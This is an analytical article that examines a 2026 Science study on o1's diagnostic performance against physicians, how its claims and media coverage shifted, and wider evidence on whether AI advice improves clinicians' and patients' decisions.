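The first preprint came out about three months after OpenAI released o1-preview. It covered only written cases and compared the model only with physicians from earlier studies. Its title already began with "Superhuman performance", but the abstract was fairly restrained. It reported that o1-preview had improved on earlier models at listing diagnoses and at reasoning about diagnosis and treatment, but not at estimating probabilities or at naming dangerous conditions at triage.

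The June 2025 version added the emergency patients. Its abstract claimed "superhuman diagnostic and reasoning abilities" in all experiments and left out the two tasks without improvement, although the new experiment didn't change those results. In addition, o1-preview had not been significantly better than the physicians at naming dangerous conditions.

The study doesn't support the word "superhuman" in the sense AI researchers often use it, for systems such as chess programs that beat the best players in the world. Attending physicians got perfect scores on 28 of their 80 written explanations, and no model can beat a perfect score. The researchers also didn't seek out the best diagnosticians to compare with the model. The word fits most of the results if it only means "better than a typical physician on the same test", but many readers would take it to mean more.

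### What changed in the journal

The team submitted the paper to *Science* on 2 June 2025. The journal accepted it on 23 February 2026 and published it on 30 April. The published version no longer used the word "superhuman" in its title, abstract or conclusions.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the title | "Superhuman performance" | "Performance" |
| Emergency patients | 79 | 76 |
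| o1 at triage | 52 right (65.8%) | 51 right (67.1%) |
| Physician 1 at triage | 43 (54.4%) | 42 (55.3%) |
| Physician 2 at triage | 38 (48.1%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| o1-preview's median on the treatment cases | 86%, one answer per case | 89%, three answers per case |
| Its estimated lead there over physicians with conventional resources | 49 points | 48.4 points |
| What LLMs have achieved | "superhuman performance on general medical diagnostic and management reasoning" | They have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" |

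The paper's main text doesn't explain why the number of emergency patients fell from 79 to 76. If nobody changed any scores, the counts imply that o1 and the two internists succeeded in five of their 27 attempts to diagnose the three missing patients over the three touchpoints. Leaving out these hard cases therefore raised the percentages for o1 and both internists.

Removing patients after seeing the scores made almost no difference to o1's leads over the two physicians, so it is little cause for concern. At triage, o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients in both versions. Its other five leads changed by at most one patient.

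Brodeur and colleagues write that the gap between o1 and the physicians was widest at triage, where there was the least information. That is still true of Physician 1, but it stopped being true of the two physicians' average when the journal version left out three patients. In the preprint, o1 led the average by 11.5 patients at triage and by 11 at the emergency physician's evaluation. In the journal version, it led by 11 at triage and 11.5 at the evaluation. Because leaving out three patients reversed the order, the experiment can't show at which of these two points o1's advantage is larger.

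Both versions used the same hospital, the same two internists and nearly all the same patients, so their similar results don't amount to a replication. The agreement shows that a few unusual patients did not produce the overall lead, but the result could still differ at another hospital or with other physicians.

The treatment cases are a slightly better test of whether the result was stable, because the researchers collected more answers from the model. The estimated lead barely changed, so the preprint's result wasn't due to one lucky set of answers, though the extra answers were to the same five cases.

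The journal version also corrects a small error about these cases. The preprint listed 176 completed cases from physicians with GPT-4 and 199 from physicians without it, while the journal version lists 178 and 197. The total is the same, so two cases were probably in the wrong group in the preprint.

Since the numbers were so similar, the milder conclusion must come from a different judgment of much the same evidence, perhaps at the request of the journal's reviewers. The paper also lists a new limitation, that the model did not always clearly improve on its predecessors, with the dangerous conditions at triage and the unpublished diagnostic cases as examples. This restores part of the concession in the December 2024 abstract.

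Two broad claims remained. The abstract still says the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, which is too strong for the same two tests. The paper also says LLMs have overtaken physicians on "most benchmarks of clinical reasoning." This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's stated limitations, that the study examined only six aspects of clinical reasoning and researchers have identified dozens of other tasks. "Most of the benchmarks in this study" would have been more accurate.

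The editor's summary, printed with the paper, refers to "brand-new emergency room patients". The patients were new to the model, but the hospital had already treated them.

### The press release

According to the Science Media Centre, the press release opened with the claim that the AI "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro called this sentence too optimistic because o1 had only suggested diagnoses and made no decisions.

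Carneiro thought the release was otherwise careful because neither it nor the paper claimed that the model was competent or safe in real care. But reporters are more likely to base a headline on a press release's first sentence than on the cautions further down.

Harvard Medical School's notice had a more careful title, which begins *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks spanning published cases* and goes on to mention emergency room data. Its text is less exact. It describes the study as a test of whether AI could handle two parts of a doctor's daily work, reading an untidy chart and choosing the next step, but no experiment combined the two. In the emergency experiment, o1 read unedited charts but only listed diagnoses. The questions about what to do next used cases that doctors had written up for teaching or testing.

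### Headlines about emergency doctors

"AI beat doctors at diagnosing emergency patients" is a fair summary of the experiment's results at triage, although there were only two doctors. Both were internists, so a headline that AI beat emergency doctors is false. The two claims are easy to confuse, especially in a short headline.

Semafor's headline, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), stays within this limit. The story compares o1's 67% with "55% for physicians", but 55% was the score of the better of the two internists. Their average was 53%, so the mistake understates the model's lead. Readers also can't tell from the wording that there were only two physicians.

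The same story reports that the head of a medical AI startup thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to use the most advanced models for second opinions. The study can't support that claim, because it showed that a model could write good second opinions but did not test whether doctors who read them would treat patients better. The startup's head also has a commercial interest in doctors using these models.

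MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Delivers More Accurate ER Diagnoses Than Doctors, Harvard Study Finds* credits o1 with "more accurate triage decisions". A triage decision is about how soon a patient needs to be seen, and the researchers never asked o1 to make one. Knowing that one patient probably has a kidney stone and another might have a blood infection helps a nurse, but the nurse still has to decide who goes first. The researchers used "triage" for the moment at which the notes were written, and the article seems to have read it as the task o1 performed.

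Angelo's story in Fortune correctly describes the two physicians as internists, but it names o1-preview instead of o1 as the model that diagnosed the emergency patients. Its headline describes AI as out-diagnosing "physicians in the ER", which many readers will take to mean emergency doctors. The headline also includes the quotation "We're already at the ceiling", which out of context sounds as if AI had reached the limit of diagnostic skill. o1-preview came close to the maximum score on some of the study's written tests, but o1 missed a third of the emergency patients' diagnoses at triage.

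Some outlets put a caution in the headline. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* adds that this doesn't mean computers will replace clinicians, and SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* tells readers not to expect AI to replace their doctor. These cautions about doctors' jobs are sound, but they don't tell readers who the model was compared with or what it had to do.

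### The corrections

NPR first wrote in its headline that the model had done better than "ER doctors". On 1 May, the day after the paper came out, Kristen Panthagani called such headlines "factually false" in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, because the study had tested no emergency physicians. NPR changed its headline the same day. In a correction, which appears in the copy published by WRVO, a public radio station in central New York, NPR explained that the study compared AI with internal medicine doctors.

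The top photo caption in NPR's corrected story still reads "Researchers tested an AI model against ER doctors". Local stations also republish NPR's stories, and early copies can stay online without the correction. One example is *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, from The Public's Radio in Rhode Island.

Panthagani later noted that the technology news site TechCrunch had also changed its headline and added some of the post's criticism. The article's URL still contains the phrase "more accurate diagnoses than emergency room doctors", presumably from the original headline. The article is dated 3 May, so the mistake was still spreading two days after NPR corrected it.

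Panthagani's main worry was that patients who remembered the headline might ask a chatbot instead of seeking emergency care, which can cost thousands of dollars in the United States. The post offers no evidence that headlines have this effect, but the worry is reasonable. The model in the study was given vital signs measured by a triage nurse and examination results written down by a doctor, which a person at home doesn't have.

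Panthagani also complains that the coverage often didn't mention that the model "wasn't ChatGPT". This is only partly right. The team did not use the ChatGPT website for the emergency patients, but OpenAI had offered both o1-preview and o1 to paying ChatGPT users. The information the model received was a more important difference.

### What the researchers said about replacing doctors

Arjun Manrai, a senior author, told NPR that nobody involved in the study thought the findings supported replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say". He still expects the technology to "reshape medicine". Adam Rodman, another senior author, told SAN he felt "a little bit queasy about how some of these results might be used".

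These warnings were clear and widely quoted, but the researchers also made stronger statements to reporters. Rodman told NPR, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." In the paper, the researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and warn that tests using cases tidied up by clinicians may overstate how well AI does with messier data. Rodman's statement is true if "works" means that o1 often named the right condition from real notes, but a listener could easily take it to mean that the model had already helped to diagnose patients.

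David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, had no part in the study and was also enthusiastic. He told NPR that the model was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", but added that nobody yet knew how to introduce it in a way that improved care. That caveat makes "possibly ready" look premature, since a medical tool is hardly ready if nobody knows how to use it to help patients.

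### Money, interests and access to the data

The funding came from the US National Institutes of Health, Harvard Medical School, Stanford University, and the Macy and Moore foundations. The paper lists no funding from OpenAI, Microsoft or any other company.

Several authors declare links to companies. The most relevant are Rodman's position at Google DeepMind and Eric Horvitz's job at Microsoft. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, the third senior author, co-founded Reaction Explorer, works as a paid expert witness and has received speaking fees or travel expenses from companies. Andrew Olson's spouse works for Exact Sciences, which makes cancer tests.

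Raja-Elie Abdulnour works for the Massachusetts Medical Society, which publishes the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the experiments used the journal's case conferences and its teaching program. The publisher may benefit when researchers treat its cases as the standard test for medical AI, but that gives it no reason to prefer the model over the physicians.

Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh called the study important in comments to the Science Media Centre. He disclosed that he and the senior authors are all editors at *NEJM AI*, a journal from the same publisher. The paper does not mention this further link, which is minor but means that Harrison was not a complete outsider.

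The study's analysis code and scoring rubrics are on Zenodo, a public archive, and the probability questions are in the supplement to the 2021 survey. Researchers have to request the case conferences and virtual patients from the journal's publisher, and the treatment cases and unpublished diagnostic cases from Rodman. Restricting access to the unpublished cases is useful because posting them online would let future models learn the answers.

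The emergency records have to stay private, but outsiders could check the statistics with only the scores. A table that gave each patient a number and listed the four Bond scores at each of the three touchpoints would reveal almost nothing about anyone's health. The paper's data access statement does not mention such a table.

The model is the least open part of the study. Aldo Faisal objected to the Science Media Centre that o1 is a closed commercial system with secret training data, so nobody outside the company can fully audit it. Because the training data is secret, the researchers could test for memorization only indirectly. Faisal is building an open competitor, but his objection is still valid. Outside researchers also depend on OpenAI to keep old models available, and can't exactly repeat the experiments after it withdraws them.

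## Whether a model's advice improves what doctors and patients do

The *Science* study tested its models without doctors using them. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of patients correctly and a model 80%. With the model's help, the doctor could end up above 80%, but could also fall below 60%, because doctors may ignore good advice, accept bad advice or ask the wrong question.

Wei Xing sees signs of overreliance on AI in the study's treatment cases. Physicians who used GPT-4 scored a median of 41%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (42%) and higher than physicians without it (34%). Xing told the Science Media Centre that doctors "may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer", and that this tendency could grow as AI becomes routine.

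### Other explanations for the matching scores

Doctors who copied GPT-4's answers would score about the same as GPT-4, and doctors who used it as a checklist might too. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the doctors with GPT-4 spent more time on each case, whereas copying usually saves time. They also wrote longer answers, which seems to account for part of their lead over the other doctors. Both findings are consistent with doctors reading GPT-4's suggestions and adding a few considerations to their answers.

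The earlier trial on diagnosis is better evidence that doctors don't generally defer to a model. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those who couldn't, and far below GPT-4 alone. If they had deferred to it, they would have come much closer to its score. The experiment with Google's AMIE on published case conferences had an intermediate result. According to a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, clinicians with AMIE listed the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases, about halfway between their 44.4% with search engines and AMIE's own 59.1%.

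Xing could still be right about the treatment cases, since doctors may defer more readily when no answer is clearly correct. Average scores can't show whether they did, but the individual answers might. In the case about atrial fibrillation, GPT-4's printed answer didn't recommend for or against starting a blood thinner. If the doctors with GPT-4 also avoided the decision more often than the other doctors, that would suggest they were deferring to it.

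### When the doctor and the model disagree

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often doctors followed good and bad advice. Their 46 participants, nearly all fully trained dermatologists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, giving 736 answers. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

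The doctors got 521 answers right on their own (70.8%). After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 of their mistakes but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones:

521 + 110 − 23 = 608 of 736, or 82.6%

By the paper's counts, CORA was right 644 times (87.5%), so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time. If they had accepted all of its correct advice and kept their own correct answers when it was wrong, they would have been right 692 times (94%). A doctor and a model can therefore do better together than either does alone, but only if the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

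These doctors could do so only some of the time. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 64% of cases. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 65%. Their choices depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| What the doctor did | Thought a source supported CORA's answer | Thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted CORA's correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
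| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations may make doctors trust wrong answers, but the CORA results do not establish this. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a doctor whom CORA had already persuaded might be quicker to see support in a source. The numbers for wrong advice are also small. Still, adding explanations does not seem to be a reliable safeguard against wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not prevent this.

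### Deliberately wrong advice

Giving some doctors bad advice on purpose is a stricter test of deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's suggestions contained no errors, while the other group's contained serious errors in three cases.

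In a newsletter, Patel gives the average scores as 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The reported difference is 14 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between these averages, presumably because of a statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

This is good evidence that doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled. It doesn't show that they would have done better without ChatGPT, because the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the missing benefit of good advice. KAUST's talk announcement *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) wrongly describes the comparison group as "unassisted physicians".

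A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared doctors with and without access to a model. All 60 were physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI, and KAUST puts the gain in diagnostic accuracy at 27.5 points. KAUST credits the training, but all the physicians had it, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model. Training may help explain why the gain was so much larger than the two points in the earlier American trial, but the doctors, their usual resources and the cases may also have differed.

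### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

If doctors are easily swayed, it might help to have them commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this on 70 physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using the six unpublished diagnostic cases and the same 19-point score. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on both. One group of 27 doctors saw GPT-4's opinion before answering, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise.

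Doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing it. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

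Assessing a case before seeing GPT-4's opinion did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. After they saw the opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

The doctor's input also influenced GPT-4's answers, even though the prompt told it to disregard that input. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it was given the doctor's answer, and in 3% of the others. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the first one out of the model's prompt. That is hard to do with ordinary medical records, which often state what the doctor suspects.

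The gains were much larger than in the 2024 trial, where doctors used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit their system's design. Pasting the whole case into it helped, because doctors could not leave out an important detail or ask too narrow a question. Experience may also have helped, since only 8% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

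The table shows how far the doctors' scores moved toward the model's, as a percentage of the gap between them. A doctor who copied every answer would close 100% of it.

| Test | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Case conferences, AMIE | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
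| Dermatology questions, CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Treatment, ordinary GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The treatment trial has the highest share, which fits Xing's reading. But GPT-4 was only eight points ahead of the doctors in that trial, so a small change in any of the three scores would change the share a lot. Doctors with a model did not score higher than the model alone in any of these tests. The shares range from 11% to 91%, so a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it will help.

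### A randomized trial in Kenyan clinics

All of these experiments used written cases or questions. The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor beside them. A tool called AI Consult reads the officers' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a serious concern. Officers can ignore its advice.

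Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer, Njeri, listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh that can mean a heart defect. She says she would have missed it without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

In a first study, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors should help patients, but the effect on their health could be much smaller because many people with minor infections recover even after a mistake.

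Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured what happened to the patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

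Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another saw 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the first clinic, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

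The adjusted result was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not establish whether the tool made a difference to patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which is fair in absolute terms because only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure to begin with.

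A panel of family physicians also reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes written with AI Consult higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, which may be partly right. But the officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and a better note doesn't always mean the patient got better care. The trial found no clear improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics, diagnosed high blood pressure or treated malnutrition.

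Deferring too little to the model may have been a bigger problem in these clinics than deferring too much. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their choice was justified in 28% of the cases. This is the opposite of what Xing fears. However, the officers saw the patients in person and may have had reasons that the notes don't show.

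The tool cost about four US cents per patient to run, and antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it were hospitalized or died, too few for a useful comparison. By one estimate, detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also a short time, since the benefit of finding an infant's heart defect may only become clear years later.

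### Google's AMIE with patients in Boston

Several of the researchers behind the *Science* study have also tested an AI system on patients at their own hospital. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients chat with AMIE before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess. This version of AMIE, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, asked patients about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

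No chat had to be stopped for safety, but the supervising physicians interjected three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. For the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

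The 90% figure may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis often depended on the judgment of a clinician who might already have read AMIE's list. Accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the cases that a test confirmed.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients fared better. Clinicians completed surveys for 60 visits and had read the transcript before 44 of them. For 57% of those 44, they thought reading it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The surveys can't show whether this meant better care or more deference to the model.

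The patients were also easier and safer to deal with than most people in an emergency department. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Each had a single main complaint, was registered as an English speaker and owned a computer. The study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancy.

### Emergency departments

Much less evidence comes from emergency departments, which supplied the cases for the best-known experiment in the *Science* study. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) surveys 46 papers on language AI for emergency care. Only one of those papers collected its data during live patient care, and none reported that an emergency department had put a system into use.

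A later prospective feasibility study, *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026), had ChatGPT-4 take patients' histories and compared its conclusions with those of the clinicians. The diagnoses agreed moderately well, but ChatGPT-4 tended to recommend admission and more tests. This caution could leave a crowded department short of beds, even if each recommendation looked safe. The study measured agreement with clinicians, not whether patients got better.

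*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early evaluation of SHAKED, a larger system that combines several language models, in a hospital emergency department. An evaluation at this stage normally comes before any trial of whether patients benefit.

The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, so the best evidence on outcomes doesn't cover the kind of patient for whom o1 had its clearest lead over the two internists.

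### When people ask a chatbot themselves

In January 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested it on written scenarios, asking whether the person should stay home, make a routine appointment, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or go to the emergency department. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*.

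You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, a post by Kristen Panthagani, describes which emergencies it missed. It did fairly well on obvious ones such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It did worse on those at an early stage, such as an asthma attack that was just beginning or the start of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In these cases the danger lies in what will happen over the next few hours, and waiting a day or two could be fatal. (The post's subtitle wrongly says that the chatbot told these people to stay home.)

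The chatbot also overestimated urgency, recommending an appointment in 64.8% of the cases where staying home would have been fine, so a general tendency to play down symptoms can't explain the emergencies it missed. It seems to have favored the middle options, which is a poor strategy for triage because the most and least urgent cases matter most.

In another scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts. The chatbot always showed its crisis message with a helpline when the description contained only the relevant facts. The message stopped appearing when the researchers added normal laboratory results, even though these had no bearing on the danger.

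These findings don't contradict o1's results at triage, because Ramaswamy and colleagues tested advice on how quickly a patient needed help, while the *Science* study tested how well o1 identified the illnesses a patient might have. A model could list diabetic ketoacidosis among five possible diagnoses and still advise an appointment the next day. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the product as it was in early 2026, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

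The scenarios were still clearer than what many people would type. Suppose the woman with a clot in her lung from the first section had a knee operation two weeks ago. At home she might write, "My chest hurts when I breathe in. I think I pulled a muscle. Should I worry?" She leaves out the operation because she sees no connection, and she doesn't know her oxygen level. She also suggests a harmless explanation that the model may adopt, as GPT-4 adopted the doctors' ideas in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

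A triage nurse's note on the same woman would give her age, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and would mention her operation if the nurse asked about recent surgery. A doctor's note would add what the doctor checked for and didn't find, such as fever or a swollen leg. These notes are short, but trained people have chosen what goes into them. Ranji points out that ChatGPT Health also gave better advice when a scenario included vital signs or laboratory results.

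Bean and colleagues gave ordinary people common medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a language model or any other source they would normally use. According to Ranji, the models gave accurate diagnoses and advice on their own, but accuracy fell sharply when participants supplied the information. Some participants left out important details or misread the reply, and the models sometimes gave too much weight to a single word or gave different answers to similar descriptions.

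A model could make up for some missing details by asking good questions, as a nurse does, but this is harder than reading a finished case. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* cites a study by Johri, Rajpurkar and colleagues in which accuracy fell in some cases from 82% to 63% when the AI had to interview the patient. AMIE's results in Boston suggest that a system designed to ask questions can do much better, but those patients had already been screened for emergencies by a clinic, unlike someone who consults a chatbot about chest pain at home.

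## What hospitals would need before using such a model

*Science* published the study with a commentary, *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?* (2026), by Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia. As their title suggests, they accept the main result, but they don't accept that it makes a model ready for hospitals. They write that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor" (quoted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*).

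The emergency experiment was less like an examination than the other five experiments. Even so, someone else chose the question and decided when o1 should answer it, whereas a doctor on a ward first has to notice that there is a question.

One of Hopkins and Cornelisse's examples is ChatGPT Health, which underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. A doctor who can recognize diabetic ketoacidosis almost always knows that it can't wait until tomorrow. Examinations tell us a lot about people because such skills usually come together, but they may not in a language model. A bad result for one product is weak evidence about another, so a hospital needs results for the product it intends to use. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, for example, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that the triage advice of OpenEvidence, an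 AI platform for clinicians, leaned toward caution.

Hopkins and Cornelisse ask for evidence on effectiveness, equity, safety and cost, and for clear accountability and continuous monitoring. A single hospital has too few patients to measure a modest effect on deaths, so several would have to pool their results. Cost is easier to study locally. It depends mostly on which tests doctors order after reading the model's suggestions, rather than on the price of running the model.

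### Supervising a model like a trainee

Hopkins and Cornelisse compare introducing AI to training doctors, who pass exams and then work under supervision until they earn more independence. The comparison suggests steps between banning a model and trusting it. A hospital could first compare the model's lists of possible diagnoses with final diagnoses without showing the lists to anyone, then show them to attending physicians, and only later to residents.

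However, a doctor may be less accurate than the model they supervise, whereas a supervisor normally knows more than the trainee. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a JAMA article, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. The dermatologists who reviewed CORA's answers, for instance, scored lower than CORA alone. They had only a written question, while a doctor on a ward can examine the patient and may know something the model doesn't. Supervision should work better on a ward, but hospitals would have to check that it does.

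A model with a misconception, such as o1-preview's about bacteria in the urine, would repeat it in every hospital that used the model, whereas trainees make different mistakes from one another. But a developer who found the misconception could correct it everywhere at once.

A hospital would need to repeat its assessment after every update to the model. A resident who is good at recognizing lung clots will still be good at it a month later, but by then a developer may have replaced the model with one that is better on average and worse at recognizing lung clots. The hospital could keep a few hundred old records with known diagnoses and test each new version on them before any doctor sees its advice.

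### A second opinion or a warning

Adam Rodman described two uses for such a model to Harvard Magazine. In one, a doctor asks the model for a second opinion. The magazine cites a 2025 study by the publisher Elsevier in which 20% of clinicians were already doing this. In the other, a program reads health records in the background and warns of a likely diagnostic error before it does harm. Rodman told Narang that this could be an "E trigger". Doctors stay in charge in both uses, and Rodman objects to "AI doctor companies" that want to remove them or minimize their supervision.

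A second opinion from the model helps only if the doctor asks for it, and a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may see no reason to ask. A program that runs in the background would alert that doctor without being asked, but it would also interrupt doctors whose diagnoses were right.

Suppose a program checks 1,000 patients. It warns about 80% of the wrong diagnoses, each time naming the right condition, and it also warns about 10% of the correct ones. The share of its warnings that are justified follows from Bayes' rule, with a wrong diagnosis in place of a disease:

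justified share = (error rate × 0.8) / (error rate × 0.8 + (1 − error rate) × 0.1)

The outcome then depends on how doctors respond. The last two columns of the table assume that they respond like the dermatologists in the CORA experiment, who accepted a correction in 64% of cases when they were wrong and gave up a right answer in 35% of cases when CORA contradicted it.

| Patients with a wrong diagnosis | Justified warnings | False alarms | Justified share | Diagnoses put right | Correct diagnoses abandoned |
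|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% | 5 | 35 |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% | 26 | 33 |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 67% | 102 | 28 |

The program is equally good in all three rows. It corrects far more diagnoses than it spoils when one in five is wrong to begin with. The two effects balance when about 6.4% are wrong, and when only one in 20 is wrong, the program spoils more diagnoses than it corrects.

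Real doctors would probably abandon fewer correct diagnoses than this, since they could order a scan before changing their minds. They would also trust the warnings less if most turned out to be false, but then they might ignore the justified ones too.

A program that gave fewer warnings could be more useful. Suppose it caught only half of the errors but raised a false alarm for just 1% of the correct diagnoses. With 50 wrong diagnoses among the 1,000 patients, it would give 25 justified warnings and about ten false alarms. If the doctors reacted as before, they would correct 16 wrong diagnoses and abandon three correct ones. The best setting also depends on the disease. A missed lung clot is more likely to kill than a missed case of gout, so a hospital might accept ten false alarms to catch one clot.

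A hospital needs to know how often its own diagnoses are wrong before it can choose the setting. To find out, it could run the program for a few months, storing the warnings instead of showing them to doctors, and have reviewers check later what each patient turned out to have. Some errors never come to light, so reviewers would count some justified warnings as false alarms. A stored warning might also have saved a patient if a doctor had seen it, so a senior doctor should probably read the most alarming ones the same day.

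### Whether to wait for trials

The outside experts who commented on the study mostly want trials with patients. David Reich, who thought the model might be ready, told NPR that such trials are hard to design, according to Michigan Public. A difficult final diagnosis makes a clear test, but Reich said the outcomes in ordinary care are "much more subtle and perhaps more diverse". For example, a patient may go home a day earlier or avoid a drug that would have made them dizzy.

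Ewen Harrison told the Science Media Centre that hospitals should neither ban these systems nor "let them drift into casual use". Harrison would test them as second opinions and judge them by whether care becomes better, safer and quicker. Gustavo Carneiro said that benchmark results can measure the quality of a model's reasoning but not the safety of a system.

Aldo Faisal also thinks a second opinion at triage could be valuable once trials have shown a benefit, but argues that the UK and Europe can't safely rely on closed American models alone and need open ones trained on their own patients' data, such as Faisal's project, Nightingale AI. Local testing seems more important than local training, because a London hospital could test an American model on its own records to see where it fails, and would have to do the same with a European one. The case for open models is stronger, because a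 hospital with its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes and so avoid unannounced updates.

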